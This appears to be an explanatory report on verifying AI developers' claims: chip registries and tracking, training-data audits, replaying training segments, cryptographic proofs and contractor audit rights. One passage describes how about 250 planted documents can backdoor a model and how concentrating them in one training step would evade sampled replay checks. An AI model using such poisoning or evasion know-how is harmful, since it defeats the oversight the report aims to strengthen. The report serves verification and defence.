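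American AI developers can legally buy as many chips as they can afford, and none of this suggests that they buy smuggled ones. But a company with money can use a shell company to move 10,000 chips without the manufacturer knowing where they went, and a developer that wanted an undeclared cluster could use the same method.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress may soon require better records. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).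 Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill doesn't prescribe a technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that periodic visits would be an option for data centres with no outside connection, where signal delay can't be used to check location.

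Because the Act covers only chips "sent abroad", it would create useful records for auditing an American developer's cluster in Malaysia, but none for a cluster in Pennsylvania.

Nvidia used to resist chip tracking, and an industry group it belongs to had called it untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free.

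Fleet Intelligence is a small program that runs on the customer's servers, and the chips contain no GPS device or remote off switch, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains. The program collects basic information about the chips and their servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It uses this information and signal delay to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

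The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small number compared with US production. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips this year, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but hasn't disclosed how it would enforce its rules or punish a customer that breaks them. It has some commercial leverage, because cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

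An auditor could ask a host for its Fleet Intelligence reports, which would be better than the host's own spreadsheet because a second company collects the data. The auditor should still find out which servers don't run the program. Nvidia also has a stake in the result, since it loses sales if a big customer turns out to be diverting chips.

Tracking may also put buyers off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for other suppliers if American chips come with built-in monitoring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Software that the customer installs and can inspect is probably easier to accept than a mechanism hidden in the chip, but it is also easier to tamper with.

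### The registry in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes much further. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards superintelligence, and it recommends that they actually do so. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to know where nearly all the chips are. (A draft treaty from the previous year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.)

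The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, whose author wrote a little of Plan A, sets out the rules. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would all register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against hackers, and those that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either country could halt the chips remotely.

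New chips are easier to account for than existing ones, because inspectors can be stationed in the few factories that make them. For existing chips, the two governments would begin with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then move to licensed "whitesites" that the other country's auditors could visit.

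A rough calculation suggests that the remaining 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is 69,000. At 40% utilisation, 69,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six weeks. By 2029 the hidden 1.5% would probably amount to more computing power. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on this scale would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, and it wants the deal to achieve its purpose before then. It doesn't claim that so much hardware is harmless, and an auditor concerned about a single large training run can't rely on that delay.

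Critics have objected most to the surveillance. The essay on Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, and most people never notice. It adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed detailed rules on certain chip sales to China. The rules require chipmakers to know their customers and to show that those customers know their own customers. They are a useful precedent for an auditor who wants duties to pass down a chain of suppliers.

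*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a better version of the objection, focused less on the registry than on the monitoring inside data centres. Plan A would use optical taps that give governments physical access to what people ask their AI models and what the models answer. If most business and politics ends up running through AI, governments would have access to nearly everything. Plan A would exempt some consumer use from data storage, but the critic sees nothing that would stop a government from dropping the exemption. Plan A's proponents replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were exempt.

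Neither answer removes the problem, since a government could still drop a bigger exemption. But the comparison with Xanax is fair for the registry alone. A list of serial numbers, owners and addresses reveals nothing about anyone's conversations, and a government or an audit firm could keep one without installing any taps.

The critic also asks what happens when the two countries disagree. Plan A gives each country elaborate means to disable the other's chips, but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The reply to this criticism concedes that the plan leaves this loose and invites better ideas. Others accused the plan of central planning. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan does involve governments more than today, but uses markets where it can, for instance by capping some quantities and letting companies trade their shares. These objections are serious for a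 treaty but matter less to a developer that hires an auditor, because the contract can name an arbitrator and the auditor has no power to switch off anyone's chips.

### Old chips, untrusted makers and rented capacity

Any registry has to start with the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners report their chips, that inspectors check the reports, and that monitoring continues from there. This approach has the same weakness as South Africa's opening inventory of enriched uranium. If an owner leaves 5,000 chips off the first list, the books will still balance in every later audit. Some older chips don't support identity attestation, and the distributor that sold them may have gone out of business. The problem shrinks somewhat as chips age, because a chip that is ten times slower than the latest model matters about a tenth as much. An auditor with a limited budget should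 look hardest for missing chips from the last two or three years.

Manufacturers outside the system cause a different problem, because whoever makes a chip creates its key and certifies its identity. A dishonest manufacturer could give two chips the same identity or leave some off its sales list, and attestation would then prove only what the manufacturer wanted. For now, the main producer outside Western control is Huawei, and its output is small. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI puts Huawei's total below 4% of Nvidia's, and blames a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. An auditor of an American developer can probably ignore Huawei, but an auditor of a Chinese developer would need access to Huawei's factory records or a way to estimate its output from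 the memory it obtained.

Rented chips are the hardest to account for, because a restricted company can use them remotely while they pass every location check and appear correctly in their owner's asset register. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies will have remote access to foreign computing power equal to a million H100s in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Nvidia now asks neoclouds to guarantee that restricted companies won't use their chips remotely, according to World Journal. In mid-November the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose data centres Chinese companies have used. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over chip rentals.

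A developer under audit could hide capacity by renting chips through a subsidiary or a broker. Avellar recommends that sellers search company filings for hidden owners before they export chips, and a cloud host could do the same before it signs a customer. She warns that such a search can't serve as continuing monitoring. A broker that was independent in January may start working for the developer in March, and the host would still see only the broker's name on the account. The audit contract should therefore require the developer to list every company it rents through. Each host should confirm how many chips those companies used, and brokers should have to name the customer behind each rental.

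## Checking claims about training data

Chip records can show that a developer had enough computing power for a training run, but not what data it used. Suppose the developer makes three claims about its data: it used a licensed news archive, it left out everything about making viruses more contagious, and it obtained all its books lawfully.

A verifier can check the first claim by finding the archive among the training files and confirming that the training run read them.

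The second claim is the hardest to prove because it covers the whole corpus. A single overlooked file makes it false, and the verifier has to know that no other files exist. Someone also has to decide what counts, since a chapter of an ordinary virology textbook might qualify.

A verifier can learn little about the third claim from the files themselves. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that fair use allowed Anthropic to train on books and to scan print copies it had bought, but did not cover the millions of pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A scanned novel and a pirated one contain the same words, so a verifier can tell them apart only from receipts, download logs or internal messages.

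### From a public summary to the full corpus

The deeper the verifier's access, the more of these claims it can test.

| Access | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Broad kinds of source; conflicts with what outsiders know | Unnamed vendors; small datasets; anything left out |
| Internal documentation | How data arrived, and which filters the developer applied | Data that nobody documented; records written afterwards |
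| Samples | Common problems | Rare ones |
| Search of the full corpus | Copies of text the verifier already has | Paraphrases, translations, deleted files |
| Re-running part of the training | Whether the declared data produced the model | Who wrote the data and how the developer got it |

Anthropic completed the EU's template for public summaries of training data for Claude Opus 5. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Developers have had to complete it for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 for older ones, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). For scraped websites, a large developer lists only the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each, so the owner of a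 small site can't tell from the list whether the developer scraped it.

The Commission can now fine developers over these summaries. Under the AI Act's recitals, it checks whether developers have met their duties but does not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. That leaves much of the checking to publishers, who can compare the list with their own server logs.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and requires some information that the EU template doesn't. Developers have to describe the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, when they collected the data, and whether they used synthetic data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own, so a developer can answer in very general terms.

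Internal documents are better evidence than training files of how a developer obtained its data. In a copyright case against Meta, court filings unsealed in January 2025 included messages in which employees discussed downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library. A search of the training files could have found the books but not these messages. Documents are weaker evidence of what went into training, because people forget to record things and can write a cleaned-up account later.

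Random sampling works for training data much as it does for chips. If 1% of the documents come from a forbidden source, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one document in a million does, the verifier needs a sample of about three million for the same chance. In either case, whoever reads the sample must also be able to recognise a forbidden document.

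Searching the full corpus avoids that problem when the verifier knows what to look for. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes that data. They searched about 9 terabytes of it for any stretch of at least 40 words that also appeared in their candidate documents, and discarded the 156 candidates with a match. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

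A looser search produces false alarms instead. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) rejected a document if at least 20% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) appeared anywhere in OLMo 2's training data. No documents passed from two of their sources, scientific papers from arXiv and a collection of mathematical proofs and code. Even the documents that passed shared about 5% of their 13-grams with the training data on average, presumably because of quotations, stock phrases and standard formulas. A verifier who finds a match therefore has to read it before concluding that the developer used the document.

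### What happened when publishers searched OpenAI's data

Copyright lawsuits provide the best public record of outsiders searching a developer's training data, although the developer in these cases is an opponent rather than a cooperating party.

In September 2024, Sarah Silverman and other authors agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and couldn't bring in phones or cameras. They could take notes but not copy the data.

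The New York Times, which had sued in late 2023, and the Daily News instead searched for their articles on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) provided by OpenAI. By mid-November 2024 their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of the machines, according to the publishers' letter to the court, quoted in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used to build the models. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that they had to redo weeks of work.

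The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, which had caused the problem, and that the drive was only meant for temporary storage. An auditor can avoid the same loss by backing up search results every day and making sure the developer's engineers can't alter the backup. The results contain extracts from the data, so the backup may have to stay on the developer's premises.

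The dispute then turned to how well OpenAI could search its own data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI in July 2026. They had questioned an OpenAI employee under oath and said the testimony showed that OpenAI could have produced the data they wanted. Most of that testimony is redacted in the public documents. A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of two years of "misrepresentations" to the court about its ability to search. These are one side's accusations, and OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the wider case.

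An auditor could settle much of this on the first day by asking the engineers who run the data system to demonstrate a search. The developer and the auditor should choose a few documents they both know are in the corpus and check whether the search finds them.

An auditor who asks for training data can also expect objections on privacy grounds. OpenAI raised them when a court ordered it to hand over 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Those conversations are the model's output rather than its training data, but many developers also train on users' chats.

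A developer has reason to prefer a voluntary audit to a lawsuit, because an audit contract can promise confidentiality that a public court can't. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a judge refused to seal filings that contained information about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

### Re-running parts of the training

Even a perfect search covers only the files that the developer provides. To show that those files produced the model, the verifier has to check the training itself.

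Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposed repeating only parts of it, borrowing a method that other researchers had developed to prove who owns a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then turned this into a check on the data. It relies on a training transcript, which is a record of the data, code and settings together with copies of the model saved along the way. The check goes roughly as follows:

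1. Before training, the developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its data, code and starting weights (the numbers inside the model). It computes a short fingerprint of them and lodges it with the verifier. Changing even one character of the data would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at that moment. It lodges a fingerprint of each one and records which documents the model read in between.
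3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random, after the developer has lodged the fingerprints.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment, trains on the declared documents and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier runs cheaper tests on all the segments, looking for signs that the model has just read the declared documents.

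The comparison in step 4 can't demand an exact match. Chips add long lists of numbers in a varying order and round as they go, so two honest runs drift slightly apart. The verifier instead calculates:

error = distance between the re-run weights and the saved weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

A small error means that the declared data and code account for nearly all of the change.

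For a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier has to re-run 29 segments if 10% are false, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The developer must not learn which segments the verifier will pick until it has committed to the run. Otherwise, the developer could train honestly on those segments and cheat on the rest.

Checking a leading model this way takes a great deal of hardware. If the earlier example of a training run on 14,500 H100s for ninety days were divided into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would occupy the same number of chips for nearly three days. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would need about 8 petabytes, plus space for the state of the training algorithm. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running segments in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the developer's secrets stay there.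 They also suggest having chips log occasional snapshots of their own memory, which would make checkpoints harder to invent, but they expect this feature to take one to five years to develop.

Recent experiments support the method, though so far only on small models. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested it on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, about a million times fewer than a leading model has. The researchers also tried to detect cheating by comparing statistics from each training step with those from their own reference run. Fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-running segments caught them. The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the reference run brought the whole check to 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation of training the model again, which would be impractical for a leading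 model.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) worked with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every training step and replays about 1% of the steps. The end of each step has to match the start of the next, so the developer can't insert an extra step without creating a mismatch in the record. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the system added at most 19% to the training time.

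They also found a weakness in the low-compute tests from 2023. A model predicts documents it was just trained on unusually well, so if the declared documents show no such effect, the developer probably didn't use them. But the effect looks much the same if the developer trained on undeclared documents as well. The tests are therefore good evidence that a developer used a dataset but poor evidence that it excluded one.

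Replaying training steps can catch added documents, but the odds depend on how the developer spreads them. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden flaw, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. If a developer puts one such document into each of 250 steps, replaying 1% of steps has about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If it puts all 250 into one step, the chance is 1%. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run, which is the easier case for the verifier. However, concentrating the documents might make the attack fail, since a single step changes a model only slightly.

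A complete transcript can also leave out what happened before it began. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train privately on one dataset and then openly on another. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the starting weights were random, or obtain a transcript for the older model they came from. It also has to confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the developer offers to customers.

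A developer can't lodge fingerprints in advance for a training run it has already finished. If the developer still has some checkpoints, a verifier can re-run segments from them, but the verifier will be relying on records that the developer could have edited. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that developers commit all checkpoints and training data to an independent body without revealing them. Computing and lodging dataset fingerprints takes very little effort for a cooperating developer, which could start with its next model even if nobody has yet agreed how to carry out the re-runs.

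### Traces in the finished model

When no transcript exists, a verifier can look for traces of a document in the finished model. A membership test measures how well the model predicts each next word in the document, since models tend to do better on text they were trained on. The test is attractive to outsiders because it doesn't require access to the training data.

It is also unreliable for single documents. Shi and colleagues tried 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models of four sizes. They scored each test by how often it ranked a document from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best test averaged 0.68. When the two sets of documents also differed in ways such as date or style, scores changed by as much as 0.42, because the tests were partly detecting those differences.

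In a cleaner experiment, Banaei and colleagues repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the resulting model with the one from the Allen Institute's own run, which was identical except for the replaced text. An outsider would not have evidence this good. Even so, the main test identified 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents it had not seen.

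If a verifier ran such a test on 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer had trained on, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. It would miss the other 96 articles the developer had trained on, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the developer excluded an article.

Claims about training data are hard to check partly because training on some documents improves a model's predictions of similar ones. In the experiment, the model got better at predicting physics and mathematics papers of the kind found on arXiv, even those it had not been trained on. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional improvement from training on a particular paper.

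Membership tests work much better on collections than on single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used in training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they compared the model with a checkpoint saved before it was trained on the documents. A cooperating developer could supply such a checkpoint without retraining anything.

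A publisher could prepare for this when it licenses an archive by pairing up a few hundred similar articles and flipping a coin to decide which article in each pair to withhold. If the developer later claimed that it hadn't trained on the archive, or had stopped doing so, the verifier could test the claim on these pairs. The withheld articles would have to be unpublished, or the developer might have found them elsewhere. The result comes from one small model, so testing a large one might take a quite different number of pairs.

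Membership tests can also be manipulated. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone can plant text in the training data that makes a test wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a document, or that it wasn't. An author with a grudge could use this to support a baseless lawsuit. Even without manipulation, a low average error rate doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular document. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes limiting the share of false identifications in a set of results, which suits an auditor who reports on a collection.

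### What cryptographic proof costs

A developer could in principle use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show how it trained a model while keeping the data private, but the amount of computation this requires is an obstacle.

Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic's test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, gives an idea of how much computation this currently takes. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and a customer can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

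Producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text with ordinary software. This is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still has serious restrictions. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and it covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the likeliest next token. Commercial services mostly do neither. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every token.

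A developer could use FlashProve to show that customers are getting the model with a certain fingerprint, but this wouldn't prove anything about training, even if the model was trained on stolen books. If a verifier has also checked a training transcript whose last checkpoint has the same fingerprint, FlashProve would connect the checked training run to the answers that customers receive.

Proving training takes far longer. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a ninety-day training run would take about 250 years on similar hardware. One reason is that the proof has to account for every intermediate number, about 2.9 terabytes of data for one such step on a 7-billion-parameter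 model.

A proof of this kind can include rules about data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which the proof fails if the developer uses a document that isn't on the approved list, and the verifier never sees the documents. A valid proof would be strong evidence that the developer excluded prohibited material, provided the approved list is sound. If somebody approved a file of hacking tutorials under the label "programming", the proof would still succeed.

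Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the expense comes from trying to prove everything. In their June 2026 design, the developer commits to its data, architecture and starting weights in advance, an auditor's device records the traffic between servers, and the developer proves only the steps that the auditor picks. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Nobody has built the system yet, and the cost estimate leaves out the auditor's costs. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the leading models. For the next few years, re-running random segments looks more practical.

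### Did Moonshot remove the hacking data?

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

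This is an exclusion claim, and the drop in score fits it. But Moonshot could have produced the same drop in other ways, such as by training the model to refuse or by giving it less practice on difficult code. Moonshot also wrote and ran the test itself. The remaining 81% does not show that Moonshot failed to remove the data, because a model can learn to find flaws from ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, which could reflect stronger general skill or relevant material that Moonshot missed.

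To confirm that Moonshot removed cyber-related data, a verifier would first need the company's definition of it. The definition matters because Moonshot says it kept general coding skills, and material that teaches how to fix a security flaw also teaches where to find one. The verifier would then need the filter, the corpus before and after filtering, and the list of what Moonshot took out. Samples from the removed documents would show whether the filter was too broad. The verifier would also need to sample the remaining documents to see whether it was too narrow, because even a filter that catches 99% of a million hacking documents would leave 10,000 in the corpus.

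The verifier should read the task code for the reinforcement-learning environments and run some of the tasks, because an environment described as "debugging" may reward the model for breaking into a server.

It also matters which training stages Moonshot filtered. The Indian Express refers to "the training corpus", but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found and removed the material from mid-training data and reinforcement-learning environments. If Moonshot filtered only those stages, K3.1 Pro could have been trained on the same tutorials during pretraining. If K3.1 Pro started from an older model's weights, it could also have inherited whatever that model had learned. Verifiers could check both possibilities with a training transcript that goes back to random weights.

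Moonshot has one unusually useful piece of evidence, the comparison version that scored 90.5%. Banaei and colleagues found that membership tests work best when the verifier has a nearly identical model trained on different documents. With both versions and the list of removed documents, a verifier could test whether the comparison version predicts those documents better than K3.1 Pro does, relative to similar documents that neither was trained on. A clear difference would be good evidence that Moonshot removed that collection from at least some stages of training. The test could not show whether the filter missed other hacking documents, since those would have gone into both versions.

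An outside test of ability would also help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government AI institutes had already tested the earlier Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Testing both versions of K3.1 Pro on the same tasks would replace Moonshot's figures with independent ones. For a government worried about hacking, these results may matter more than the training data, because the danger comes from what a model can do.

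### Data written by other models

Moonshot's claim is harder to check because AI models write some of the training data. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's paper on an earlier model, describes a large-scale system for generating examples of an AI using tools. If a later version of that system generated hacking exercises, a filter on web text would not remove them, so a claim that such material was removed has to cover generated data too.

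Synthetic data also carries over what another model learned. A model trained on a thousand novels can write summaries and imitations of them, and a developer that trains on those can truthfully say that none of the novels is in its files. A search for 40-word overlaps would probably find nothing. The verifier would have to ask what the first model was trained on, and if that model belongs to another company, the developer may have no way to find out.

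Some companies are open about using other firms' models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone auditing Inkling's data would therefore also have questions about Moonshot's data. Because Kimi's weights are published, an auditor can at least run the model that generated the data for Inkling.

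In another, disputed case, Forkast reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. An auditor would find the text alone inconclusive, since answers from Fable and another good model can look much the same. Better evidence would come from Moonshot's account records and payments, and from Anthropic's logs of who asked for what.

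For each synthetic dataset, a developer should record the model and version that generated it, the prompts, any source documents in them, and the filters it applied afterwards. A verifier with access to that model can rerun some of the prompts. The replies will usually differ in wording because most services choose words partly at random, but they should be nearly identical if the developer saved the random settings and the rerun uses the same software.

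With FlashProve, a firm that sells synthetic data could offer a stronger check by attaching a proof that a particular model wrote each example. At 110 tokens per second, proving a billion tokens would take one H100 about 105 days, or a hundred of them about a day. That is affordable for a valuable dataset, though every example would have to meet FlashProve's restrictions. The buyer would know which model wrote the data, but not what that model was trained on or whether its owner allowed it to be used this way.

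## Reaching contractors and their subcontractors

A developer may know which model wrote a dataset, but people also designed the tasks, graded the answers and tested the finished model. Most of them work for other companies, and some work for those companies' subcontractors.

### The firms behind a model

Some of the largest suppliers recruit experts to write and grade examples. Mercor, a three-year-old San Francisco company, finds doctors, lawyers and engineers for this work and hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

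Mercor has competitors of similar size. Handshake began as a job site for graduates, and The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI.

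Much of the new work is building practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A Scale AI manager told Alex Kantrowitz that these made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). AllMind AI's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents* mentions a report that Anthropic was considering spending over $1 billion on such tasks.

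| Kind of contractor | Examples | What it handles | Who may stand behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recruiters and data labellers | Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake | Instructions, answers, grades | Freelancers, recruiting agencies |
| Makers of practice tasks | Mechanize, Bespoke Labs | Task code and scoring programs | Freelance experts and programmers |
| Outside testers | Irregular, Apollo Research, METR | Unreleased models, test results | Cloud hosts, specialist subcontractors |
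| Staffing firms | GlobalLogic | The working hours of people who rate answers | Smaller staffing agencies |
| Software vendors | Slack, Okta, Airtable | Messages, logins, project records | Other vendors, open-source projects |

People who work at AI companies sometimes invest in other companies in the supply chain. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors who include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup in which Mercor's chief executive had invested (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone who approves a purchase owns part of the seller.

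Staffing firms are the clearest example of how pay can differ between a contractor and its subcontractors. In September 2025, WIRED reported that people who rated answers for Google's AI earned $28 to $32 an hour if the contractor GlobalLogic employed them, and $18 to $22 if one of its subcontractors did. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. An auditor who read only GlobalLogic's payroll would have missed the lower-paid workers.

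### How far an audit right reaches

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If Anthropic's contract with Mercor contains an audit right, an auditor can read Mercor's records. But a recruiting agency that Mercor hired owes the auditor access only if Mercor's contract with the agency contains a flow-down clause, which extends the audit right to subcontractors.

If 80% of the contracts at each tier include a usable audit right, the auditor can reach 80% of first-tier work, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of second-tier work, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of third-tier work. To reach 80% of third-tier work, about 93% of the contracts at every tier would need to include that right.

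This assumes that gaps are random, and they probably aren't. A supplier that dislikes audits can move work it doesn't want examined to a subcontractor whose contract lacks the clause.

The word "usable" also hides a lot. A right to one visit a year, after sixty days' notice, by an auditor whom the vendor has approved, is worth very little. A better clause would oblige the vendor to do the following:

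- name its subcontractors before they start
- keep work and payment records for an agreed period
- let the auditor speak to workers without managers present
- report security incidents within days
- put the same terms in its own subcontracts

European privacy law already has roughly this arrangement. A firm that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must impose the same data-protection duties on that processor. Lawyers for AI developers can therefore start from the data-protection clauses they already use.

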